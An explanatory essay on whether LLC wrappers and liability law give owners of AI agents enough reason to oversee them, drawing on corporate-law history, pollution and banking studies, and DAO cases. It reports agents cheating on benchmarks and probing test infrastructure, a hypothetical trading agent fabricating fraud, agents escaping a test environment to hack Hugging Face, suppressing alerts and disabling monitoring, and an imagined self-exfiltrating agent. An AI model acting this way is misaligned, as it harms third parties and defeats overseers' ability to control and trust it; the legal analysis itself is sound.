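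Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Rates can also differ between models from the same developer. For Google, Gray Swan measured 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Nobody has shown that these rates predict fraud by trading agents, but suppose they did, and the 10 percent chance of fraud applied to an agent running on Gemini 4 Neon. Switching to GPT-6.2 Astra would cut the chance to 1 percent, the same reduction an investor would get by spending $46,100 on other oversight. The switch would be worth $180,000 a year to an investor without an LLC, $22,500 to one with an LLC and $2,250 to one with ten LLCs. If the more honest agent earned $30,000 a year less because it passed up some profitable tricks, only the investor without an LLC would choose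 it.

Owners also have reason to avoid a model that cheats because it may cheat them. An owner who asks for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests has lost money. This gives developers a commercial reason to reduce cheating, whatever the liability rules are. That reason is weaker for the false reports about the drug maker, which would have made the investor money if nobody had traced them.

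A cheaper precaution is to tell the agent not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried this with 22 models on a set of cybersecurity problems. Strict instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tests by cheating. Four cheated more under the instructions, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

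Instructions take about five minutes to write, so even an owner with very little at stake has reason to write them. If they reduced the chance of fraud by the same proportion, they would save the investor with ten LLCs about $1,900 a year. The prediction that she spends nothing on oversight is therefore wrong for precautions this quick. A cap on liability mainly discourages expensive precautions, such as paying someone to review what the agent does.

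The investor may not be able to avoid that expense by asking the agent whether it did anything wrong. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested this approach and found it unreliable. Models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that bonuses and penalties will work on software that doesn't necessarily care about money. Programmers might be able to make it care, but Kolt warns that an agent with its own financial interests could have a conflict of interest with the person it works for. Kolt also argues that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and no bonus would fix incompetence. The cheating results suggest that incompetence is only part of the problem, since many of those agents found a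 way around the task.

Kolt argues that monitoring may be ineffective when agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at a speed and scale that people can't match. The investor's agent posted its reports under dozens of names in one afternoon. If she paid an assistant to read its logs every Monday, the assistant would find the posts after the shareholders had sold. An agent may also create other agents to help it, so the first agent's log might not contain the posts at all. Restrictions set in advance, such as blocking the agent from posting online, don't depend on anyone reading the logs in time, but they make the agent less useful.

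If oversight is less effective, a cap on liability can lead an owner to spend nothing on it. Suppose it took five times as much money to achieve the same reduction in risk, so that the chance of fraud after spending x dollars was p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x/100,000). An investor without an LLC would spend $69,300, which would reduce the chance of fraud from 10 percent to 5 percent. With any wrapper that held $1 million or less, she would spend nothing.

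The lost oversight matters less in this case because it wouldn't have prevented much harm. Oversight and harm together would cost $169,300 a year without the LLC and $200,000 with it, a much smaller gap than in the original example. The LLC's effect on whether the investor runs the agent at all matters more, because it lowers the annual earnings she would need to expect from $169,300 to just over $25,000.

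## Did limited liability make company owners less careful?

In most cases economists have measured, owners and managers took more risks when the law reduced what they could lose. The effects were often modest, and some comparisons of banks found no clear difference. No AI agent ran any of these businesses, so the evidence applies to the investor's LLC only as far as her position resembles a factory owner's or a banker's.

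### How limited liability spread

Before the nineteenth century, people who wanted to form a company usually needed a charter granted to that company alone. In 1811, New York passed an early landmark of general company law, which let five or more people form a manufacturing company by filing a certificate. Courts held that if such a company dissolved with unpaid debts, a shareholder with $1,000 of stock might have to pay another $1,000, so owners' losses were capped at about twice their investment.

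England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, even though each shareholder could owe all of the company's debts. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, Parliament let such companies incorporate from 1844 but did not limit their owners' liability until 1855. That year's Limited Liability Act required at least 25 shareholders, and the Companies Act of 1862 required seven, so an investor could not have used either act on her own.

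Some places kept shareholders liable for longer. Massachusetts adopted limited liability in 1830 and Rhode Island in 1849. From 1849 to 1931, California made each shareholder pay part of the company's unpaid debts, in proportion to their holding. Most American bank shareholders had double liability until the 1930s, so they could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. An article from the University of Warwick explains that bank directors faced this too, because the law required them to own many shares.

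California still industrialized, and Massachusetts and Rhode Island did not conspicuously fall behind neighbors that had adopted limited liability earlier. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that large companies can attract investors without limited liability. They don't claim that the old rules made owners more careful. Accidents big enough to bankrupt a large company were rare at the time, and nobody had collected the evidence needed to compare how owners behaved.

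Nineteenth-century supporters of limited liability mostly wanted to raise capital. Railways and mills needed more money than a few rich families would provide, and people with small savings could not supervise the managers. Under the older rules, a widow with £50 in a railway could have lost her house because of a decision she had never heard about. She would also have had to worry whether the other shareholders could pay their part of the company's debts. Limited liability let her invest passively and made her shares easier to sell.

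These reasons hardly apply to the investor, who already has the $250,000, has no fellow shareholders to check on and doesn't plan to sell shares. Like the widow, she may not be able to follow what is being done for her, but she can rewrite her agent's instructions in a few minutes, while the widow could not instruct the railway's managers. The old reasons would apply better to a company that sold shares to the public to run thousands of agents. Easterbrook and Fischel made a similar distinction in 1985, noting that many benefits of limited liability for ordinary shareholders don't extend to a parent company that owns a subsidiary.

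### The case for unlimited liability

Hansmann and Kraakman begin their 1991 argument with a company much like the investor's, with one shareholder who is rich enough to pay for any harm it might cause. Limited liability leads her to spend too little on precautions, as the model in the previous section showed, and draws too much money into dangerous businesses. She has even less reason to be careful if she lends the company money instead of investing it, or if she can close the company before its victims discover that they have been harmed. State laws commonly let victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, but some industrial diseases take decades to appear.

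Defenders of limited liability argue that without it, the fear of ruin might stop people from starting useful small businesses. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that courts could reduce damages for small owners, and that most small firms can buy liability insurance. They also see no reason to assume that a business should exist if it could not survive paying for the harm it causes, because its victims are subsidizing it.

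For companies with many shareholders, the proposal would have each pay in proportion to her holding. Suppose a wealthy investor owns 5 percent of a hotel company and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Under partnership rules, the investor could owe the whole $200 million. Under the proposal, she would owe $10 million, and the victims would probably never collect most of the other $190 million.

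The first main reply is that collecting from thousands of shareholders would cost more than it was worth. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that institutions already held about 45 percent of American shares, and that bankruptcy trustees routinely collect from thousands of debtors. They also expect shareholders to be able to pay. If a judgment exceeded a company's value by 500 percent, a shareholder with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in that company would owe $25,000.

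The second reply concerns share markets. Shareholders who heard about an explosion might sell at once to people who couldn't pay. To prevent this, Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers knew that claims were very likely, if that came first. Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that capital markets would still defeat the plan, largely because courts could not easily reach shareholders abroad. Janet Cooper Alexander saw similar obstacles between American states. Hansmann and Kraakman had conceded that the international problem was serious, since a country that refused to enforce such judgments might attract thinly funded companies from other countries. Liability rules can also change who owns shares. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* links double liability to more concentrated shareholding.

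LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes avoiding the collection problem by letting plaintiffs sue whoever controlled the company when it did wrong, usually in a single lawsuit. Liability would depend on actual control, not the ability to control. An owner who never interferes with her AI agent might therefore argue that she wasn't in control, so applying the rule to AI without changes would be risky.

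Both main replies are much weaker in the investor's case, because a court would have to collect from only one person and nobody trades shares in her LLC. However, Hansmann and Kraakman oppose a special rule for sole owners because it would be too easy to avoid. A parent company could sell 5 percent of its subsidiary to outsiders, and the investor could give 5 percent of her LLC to her brother.

They also partly answer Schley's question about where the uncompensated victims are. If a company worth $3 billion does $10 billion of damage, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion, since they could never collect more than $3 billion. The company survives, and nobody counts the case as a failure to pay. Other failures are easier to see. A trust set up to pay Johns-Manville's asbestos victims spent its $1.7 billion on 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated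 $6 billion.

### Moving dangerous work into small companies

The effects of limited liability are hard to measure because a country usually has only one liability rule at a time. An older encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw called the evidence "extremely limited" for this reason. Most of the useful studies rely on a change in the law that affected some owners and not others.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace chemicals that cause disease many years later. A large manufacturer that expects lawsuits can hand the dangerous work to a small, separate company with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small companies in hazardous industries multiplied faster than overall industrial trends would suggest between 1967 and 1980, a period in which liability rules changed. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability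 had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20 percent.

Hansmann and Kraakman point out that these data don't distinguish subsidiaries of large firms from independent companies. The study also counts companies rather than accidents. It is good evidence that businesses reorganize when they expect to be sued, but weaker evidence that the new companies were more careless.

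A later study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compares American states with and without strict liability for pollution, under which a polluter pays even if it was careful. Strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, but this result appears only when the analysis treats the choice of liability rule and the level of pollution as influencing each other. Small firms, which were partly sheltered because they had less to lose, may have specialized in riskier processes. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, which casts some doubt on how general the pattern in Ringleb and Wiggins is.

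### The Bestfoods rule

The best evidence on parent companies comes from a Supreme Court decision about toxic waste. The 1980 federal law known as Superfund makes the "owner or operator" of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Court considered when the site owner's parent company must pay too.

The site was a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, which later changed its name to Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy the plant in 1965 and sold it in 1972. The next owner went bankrupt in 1977. State officials then found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste, and the cleanup was expected to cost tens of millions of dollars.

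The trial court held CPC liable, mainly because it owned all of the subsidiary, chose its board and put its own officials in top positions. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes the two ways the Court left open to hold a parent liable. A parent is derivatively liable for what its subsidiary did if a court pierces the corporate veil, and directly liable for its own actions if it operated the polluting plant itself.

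According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a parent is directly liable only if it managed or directed the plant's operations on matters such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules. Controlling the subsidiary isn't enough. A parent can monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. It becomes one when its own people act at the plant in ways that are "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight".

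Many of the subsidiary's managers also worked for CPC. The Court said that such people can "change hats", and that judges should generally presume they are wearing the subsidiary's hat when they act for the subsidiary. But CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, had issued instructions about how the subsidiary should respond to regulators, although he held no position there. The Court thought this was enough to raise the question of whether CPC had operated the plant, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

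Knowing about pollution doesn't make a company an operator either. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) reports that a federal appeals court applied the Bestfoods test to the US government, which allegedly knew that a plant was piling waste on its site, and held that this knowledge was not enough. A parent company could therefore receive monthly reports of leaking drums, do nothing, and avoid direct liability under Superfund.

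A parent company can limit its liability by staying out of its subsidiary's operations, even when getting involved would do some good. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a plant will need a cleanup costing $40 million more than the subsidiary can pay. The parent could halve that chance by sending its own waste expert for $1 million. If it stays away, it owes nothing. If it sends the expert and becomes an operator, it pays $1 million plus an expected $2 million for cleanup. The expert would prevent $2 million of expected harm for $1 million, but the parent would be $3 million worse off on average. Supervising a precaution this way is safe for the parent only if the precaution nearly eliminates the danger.

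The owner of an AI agent could face a similar choice if courts borrowed the rule. If a bank owned the LLC and one of the bank's engineers decided what the agent could post online, the engineer would be in much the same position as Williams. The bank could reduce its risk of liability by telling her to leave the agent alone or by giving her a second job title at the LLC, but neither change would make the agent safer. However, Bestfoods concerns one environmental law, and an owner who ignores a known danger may face harsher treatment under other laws.

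### What the plants did next

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the decision to test whether parent companies respond to their own liability. Before 1998, federal appeals courts covering about half the plants in the study held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary, or in some regions if it merely could have. The other courts already required veil piercing. The decision therefore gave parents new protection for plants in California, for example, but changed little for plants in Texas.

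Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, using the amounts of each toxic chemical the plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. In effect, they compared plants on either side of the legal divide that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. They focused on ground pollution, such as waste in landfills, because that is what Superfund mostly deals with.

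| What they measured | Change at plants whose parents gained protection |
|---|---|
| Ground pollution, all subsidiaries | Up 5 to 9 percent |
| Ground pollution, subsidiaries of publicly traded parents | Up about 17 percent |
| Ground pollution, plants with no parent company | No clear change |
| Air and water pollution | No clear change |
| Improvements to equipment and processes that reduce waste | Down roughly 15 to 35 percent |
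| Better record-keeping, maintenance and similar practices | No clear change |
| Output and jobs | No clear change |

If a local recession or a change in public attitudes had caused the increase, pollution would probably have risen at the plants with no parent company too. Output did not change, which suggests that the plants with parent companies were not simply making more goods. They were cutting back on prevention, specifically the kind that tends to require new equipment, while keeping cheaper practices such as better record-keeping.

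The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, where a parent's protection from liability matters most. It was also larger when the parent was close to financial distress. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the affected and unaffected subsidiaries within each group differed in several other ways. The pollution data are also self-reported, although the agency audits them and can punish false reports.

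An increase of 5 to 9 percent is small compared with the one in the previous section's example, where the LLC made fraud eight times as likely. But Bestfoods removed only part of the parents' liability. The subsidiaries still owed their own cleanup costs, courts could still pierce the veil, and a separate law regulated waste at working plants. The investor's LLC removes most of her liability, and no comparable regulator inspects her agent.

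Newer work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies within a corporate group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. Extra layers may make parent companies less careful, but companies with especially dirty operations may also add layers because they expect to be sued.

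### Bankers with more to lose

Bankers are a closer match for the investor in one way, because many of them ran the business and had their own money at stake. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to new marriages, so a bank president who had married before his state's law still risked his wife's property as well as his own.

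Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. The comparison is persuasive because few bankers would have timed their weddings so that they could take more risks with their banks, though those who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age.

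Less liability could still be worthwhile if it led banks to finance useful but risky projects. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect among about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, then an expensive technology, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the change in the law. At least among these firms, bankers' extra caution didn't seem to hold back investment.

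Studies of double liability for bank shareholders are more mixed. In *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, Mitchener and Richardson (2013) examined its abolition in the 1930s and found that banks in states where shareholders had faced extra liability had used less borrowed money and made fewer loans per dollar of capital. Grossman (2001) also found that banks took fewer risks in states with double liability, but the difference did not hold during widespread financial distress.

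On the other side, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Does More “Skin in the Game” Mitigate Bank Risk-Taking?* (2018) compared double-liability banks with state banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. The double-liability banks held more cash but had slightly thinner capital cushions, so it wasn't clear that they were safer. The result was tentative, and the New York Fed's economists were still collecting data from more states.

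Extra liability for shareholders might not reduce a bank's risk, according to Liberty Street Economics (2018), the New York Fed's blog. If shareholders must help repay depositors, the depositors have less reason to watch the bank or to withdraw their money when they hear bad news. This works against the owners' added caution, so in theory the bank's overall risk could rise or fall.

This explanation applies to the investor's broker but not to the drug maker's shareholders. A broker who knew that the investor would cover the LLC's debts might stop checking what the agent was doing. The shareholders were never watching the agent, so they wouldn't watch it any less if the investor were liable to them. The weak results for banks are therefore less reassuring when the victims are strangers.

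### From factories and banks to AI agents

A parent company that orders a better conveyor belt can expect less chemical waste to spill. Monitoring an AI agent may prevent harm much less reliably. If so, owners would monitor less even without a wrapper, and adding one would reduce monitoring by less, as in the previous section's last example. The pollution findings could therefore overstate how much wrappers reduce monitoring.

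In other respects, an agent is much easier to control than a factory. The investor can stop her agent from posting online by changing a setting, without replacing equipment or persuading a plant manager. The evidence from the plants supports the earlier prediction that a cap on liability mainly discourages expensive precautions.

The bank study is limited in a different way, because the New England bankers approved the risky loans themselves, whereas nobody told the investor's agent to invent a failed drug trial. Lower liability could make her choose a more aggressive trading strategy, as it seems to have made the bankers choose riskier loans. Their example is weaker evidence about whether lower liability would also make her worse at noticing behavior she neither ordered nor expected.

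Limited liability could also affect the agent's own decisions, depending on its instructions. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, which gave them more to gain from risk. An investor could accidentally create the same incentive by telling the agent to maximize the LLC's expected value, because it would ignore any harm the LLC couldn't pay for.

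## When can a court reach the people behind the wrapper?

After the investor's LLC has paid its $250,000, the drug maker's shareholders are still $1.75 million short. They could try to collect the rest from the investor or from her agent's developer. Their lawyers would use four arguments, each requiring different evidence.

| Argument | Who would pay | What the shareholders must show |
|---|---|---|
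| Veil piercing | The LLC's owner | She treated the LLC as an extension of herself, and respecting it would lead to fraud or injustice |
| Negligence | Anyone who was careless | That person owed them a duty of care and broke it, which caused their loss |
| Acts done through software | Whoever used the agent | The law treats the agent's act as the user's own |
| Product liability | The developer | The model was defective and caused a kind of harm that the law covers |

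Only veil piercing sets the LLC aside. The other arguments leave it in place and look for someone who is liable anyway.

### Veil piercing and the taxi fleet

The test for veil piercing varies by state but usually has two parts. First, the owner must have controlled the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, for instance by paying personal bills from its account. Second, treating the company as separate from its owner must lead to fraud or injustice. An unpaid judgment doesn't normally count as an injustice by itself, since everyone who asks a court to pierce the veil has one. Courts often apply the law of the state where the company was formed, and Delaware's courts are among the strictest.

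The best-known American case about low capital is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. A taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation had run down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. Seon was one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company owned two taxis and carried $10,000 of insurance on each, the legal minimum. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton personally, alleging that the companies shared financing, supplies, employees and a garage.

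The court dismissed the claim against Carlton but let Walkovszky rewrite it. Judge Stanley Fuld explained that a victim might collect from all ten companies if they were really one business. But to reach Carlton's own money, Walkovszky had to allege not just that the companies shared a garage, but that Carlton was running the taxis as a personal business, for example by moving personal funds in and out of the companies whenever it was convenient.

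Thin insurance didn't show it either. New York let people form companies precisely to limit their liability, and many taxi companies carried only the minimum insurance. If that minimum was too low to protect the public, Fuld thought, the legislature should raise it. Piercing the veil for low capital alone would in effect have raised the minimum after the accident. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, arguing that the owners had deliberately left too little money in companies that were bound to injure people, and had drained the income. Walkovszky later alleged that Carlton was running the fleet in a personal capacity, and in 1968 the courts let that claim proceed.

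If the investor in the earlier example expected a court to treat her ten LLCs as one business, she would again have a reason to spend $4,500 a year on oversight, even though the court still could not reach her other $4.75 million.

An AI agent could make piercing the corporate veil harder. Owners of small companies often expose themselves to piercing by mixing accounts or skipping paperwork, and an agent can keep separate, orderly books for ten companies. An owner who leaves every decision to the agent also looks less like someone who dominates the company for her own ends. Delaware's draft bill would give low capital more weight by reopening some of these arguments when an AIC falls short on capital.

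### The owner's own carelessness

Limited liability doesn't protect people from claims over their own negligence. The shareholders could argue that the investor herself chose an unreliable model, gave it a reckless instruction or failed to supervise it. A court would compare her conduct with that of a reasonable person. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose blocking the agent from posting online would have cost the investor $1,000 and cut the chance of fraud from 10 percent to 1 percent. The block would have prevented $180,000 of harm on average, so she would have trouble defending her decision not to use it.

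The shareholders' bigger problem is that they lost only money. Nobody injured them or damaged their property. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a case about stolen cryptocurrency, the US District Court for the Southern District of California noted that people in California can recover purely economic losses for negligence only in exceptional cases, mainly when the two sides have a "special relationship". California's Supreme Court had applied this limit in 2019, when it refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost after a gas leak drove away residents.

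The cryptocurrency users got past this obstacle at the first stage of their case. They were customers of the platform, they alleged that it had promised to keep their money safe, and earlier hacks had made another one foreseeable. The drug maker's shareholders had never dealt with the investor or her LLC. They could sue under securities law, which covers false statements that move share prices, but securities fraud claims generally require intent or recklessness. It would be easier to hold the investor liable for negligence if her agent had steered a delivery robot into someone.

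### Acts done through software

An employer is usually liable for what its employees do wrong at work, even if the employer was careful. Mackey argues in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* that this rule fails for autonomous agents because it requires a human employee to be liable first. Courts can avoid this problem by treating the agent as a tool and its acts as the user's own. The Canadian tribunal did much the same when it held the airline responsible for its chatbot.

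Criminal law is harder to adapt because it often requires intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent then pursues by committing a crime. The agent has no legal capacity for intent, and the user didn't intend the crime. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create separate offenses for knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards.

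Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are less worried about such gaps. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that humans are responsible for what their agents do and that agents should not become legal persons. They also expect interactions between programs to help keep agents in check. For example, a payment service can refuse an agent's request.

Their argument is a good answer to people who say nobody is responsible for an agent, but it helps less when the responsible party can't pay. If the LLC is the agent's user, treating the false reports as the user's own act only gives the shareholders a claim to the same $250,000.

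California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming its autonomy. This supports the view that people answer for their agents. But the law doesn't create a new right to sue. A claimant who alleges negligence must still prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and damage. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault.

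AB 316 would bar the investor from arguing in a California court that the agent acted by itself. She could still argue that no reasonable owner would have expected a trading agent to invent a failed drug trial, which is nearly the same point. That argument will weaken as more agents misbehave in public, because each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. AB 316 doesn't change limited liability, so it may help victims win against an LLC but doesn't increase what the LLC can pay.

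### Suing the developer

Under product liability law, an injured person can often sue a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. American courts are still working out when AI software counts as a product. Claims for purely financial loss usually fail under product liability law too.

Some claimants have also tried to reach the people who run the developer. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The complaint includes claims for negligence and strict liability. An executive isn't liable for a company's debts merely because of the job, so Florida would have to connect Altman personally to the alleged wrongs.

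The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, so the maker of a defective AI system is liable regardless of fault, "just as if it were a defective microwave oven" (Mackey). The rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Makers can also be liable for defects they introduce through later updates.

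However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally, and only individuals can claim. It would help someone whose AI agent wiped the family photographs, but not investors who sold shares in a panic or a company whose servers an agent had broken into.

The European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault. Under some conditions, the directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. It would also have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems. Without it, a European in the shareholders' position depends on one country's ordinary negligence or fraud law. Mackey sees a remaining gap when an agent harms someone without being defective.

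### DAOs without a valid wrapper

Courts have found it easier to reach people who never formed a company. Three cases about DAOs show how, though none involved an AI agent.

| Case | Who sued, and why | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | A regulator, over an illegal trading platform | Default judgment, June 2023 | A penalty of $643,542, a trading ban and an order to shut the website |
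| *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* | Users, over a $55 million theft | Motion to dismiss, March 2023 | The negligence claim went ahead against some of the alleged partners |
| *Samuels v. Lido DAO* | A token buyer, over unregistered securities | Motion to dismiss, November 2024 | The claim went ahead against the DAO and three of four investors |

The judge had already classed Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association. Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) explains that this made it a "person" under the law in the case, which defines the word to include associations. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* attributed this to the risk that anyone who appeared would be identifying themselves as a member who owed the DAO's debts. The judge considered briefs from outside groups, but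 a judgment without a defendant in court is a weaker precedent than a contested one.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had already dealt with the founders separately, in an administrative order that found them liable both as people who controlled the earlier LLC and as members of the DAO (CFTC, 2023).

*Sarcuni* concerned the same project under its earlier name. A hacker tricked one of its developers into opening a malicious file, obtained the developer's private key and used it to take users' money. Nineteen users who had lost $1.7 million sued. The DAO offered a repayment plan that, according to their complaint, would take thousands of years.

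The judge held that the users had plausibly alleged a general partnership among everyone who held the DAO's tokens. The founders had chosen not to register an LLC for the DAO, and one of them, Kyle Kistner, had said on a public call that regulators would find nothing to act on because "we've given it all to the community". Kistner argued that the users had no grounds to pierce the veil of the founders' companies. The judge said they didn't need to, because they were suing him as a partner in the DAO. The judge dismissed the claims against two of those companies because the users hadn't alleged that either held tokens, managed the DAO or shared its profits.

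In *Samuels*, the judge looked at what each investor had done. JD Supra reports that he thought the complaint "easily" made Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz partners, as they had allegedly helped guide the DAO or presented themselves as participants in its governance. Dragonfly was a closer call. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that the judge dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't allege that it had taken part in governance. Critics quoted by DL News complained that even posting in a DAO's forum might now make someone liable.

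In September 2025, the court in the Lido case ruled that the defendants had waived any right to arbitration (Donoho, 2025, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*). That kept the dispute in court but didn't decide who was a partner. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so neither *Samuels* nor *Sarcuni* established that the tokenholders were partners.

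If they were partners, a victim could collect the whole debt from any one of them, because California partners are liable "jointly and severally". In the earlier example of the unregistered DAO, the shareholders could have pursued the investor's richest friend for the whole shortfall. Registering an LLC would have removed this risk, since California law doesn't treat a business formed under the LLC statute as a partnership. The shareholders would then have had to pierce the veil or prove that somebody was personally at fault.

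### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, writes that there were about 700 agents and that they were trying to beat a benchmark whose tasks were often impossible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days, which OpenAI says it learned about from Hugging Face.

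California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to how the company operates and make it give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

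OpenAI built the models, ran the test and has plenty of money, so California could sue it directly without piercing the corporate veil. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state's new safety law didn't apply to the incident and that the lawsuit relies on older laws about nuisance and unfair competition. This fits Desai and Riedl's view that existing law can handle AI agents, although the state hasn't yet won the case.

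Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want a more direct rule. On October 1, they announced a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. Supporters of such liability argue it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, contrasts OpenAI's agents with an imaginary one called Lucy. Lucy moves money into a digital wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez writes that nobody has documented such a system but that no technical barrier prevents one. If Lucy broke into Hugging Face, the company would know what had attacked it but might have nobody to sue.

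Bayern's zero-member LLC falls between these cases. A victim could sue the LLC and might find the founder's name in old records. A founder who carelessly released a dangerous agent could still be liable for doing so after withdrawing from the company. The claim would be harder to prove after ten years of updates to the agent, and worth little if the founder had died or moved the money abroad.

### Does an owner gain by not looking?

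Several of these rules seem to reward owners who stay uninvolved. The court dismissed Robot Ventures from the Lido case because nobody had alleged that it took part. Under Bestfoods, a parent company that runs its subsidiary's waste disposal can be liable for the cleanup costs, while one that only monitors the subsidiary usually isn't. An owner who never opens her agent's logs is also harder to accuse of intending a fraud.

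Negligence law, by contrast, can hold people who have a duty to supervise liable for what they failed to notice. The users in *Sarcuni* alleged that the DAO's partners should have supervised developers so that one person's mistake could not expose everyone's money, and the judge let the claim proceed. California accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and under that theory OpenAI would not be excused by showing that it didn't notice them.

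The earlier model of the investor's choice shows how much depends on which approach a court takes. Assume again that the LLC always pays up to $250,000 when the agent commits fraud, and that courts consider $46,100 of oversight reasonable. The investor pays the remaining $1.75 million only if a court holds her personally liable.

| When the investor is personally liable | She spends on oversight | Chance of fraud |
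|---|---|---|
| Never | $4,500 | 8% |
| Only if she gets involved | $0 | 10% |
| One time in four, if she was careless | $24,700 | 3% |
| Always, if she was careless | $46,100 | 1% |

A rule based purely on involvement is worse than full protection. The agent would cost her $66,100 a year in oversight and expected damages if she got involved, compared with $25,000 if she stayed away, so she would stay away and not buy even the $4,500 of oversight. But a negligence rule can work even if courts don't always enforce it. A one-in-four chance of personal liability makes her spend more than five times as much on oversight as she would with full protection, and at about one in three she would take full care.

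For an owner who deploys the agent herself, the bottom two rows are closer to existing law, at least where the agent injures someone. Starting the agent counts as involvement, and she can't undo that by ignoring it afterwards. Deliberate ignorance is also risky, because in a 2011 patent case the US Supreme Court drew on criminal law to treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An owner who turned off the logs after a worrying email might fall under that rule, but one who never had reason to suspect her agent would not.

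Monitoring agents does carry a legal risk, because it creates evidence. Boone reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that kept no count could not have made that admission, but the state might then have accused it of failing to keep one.

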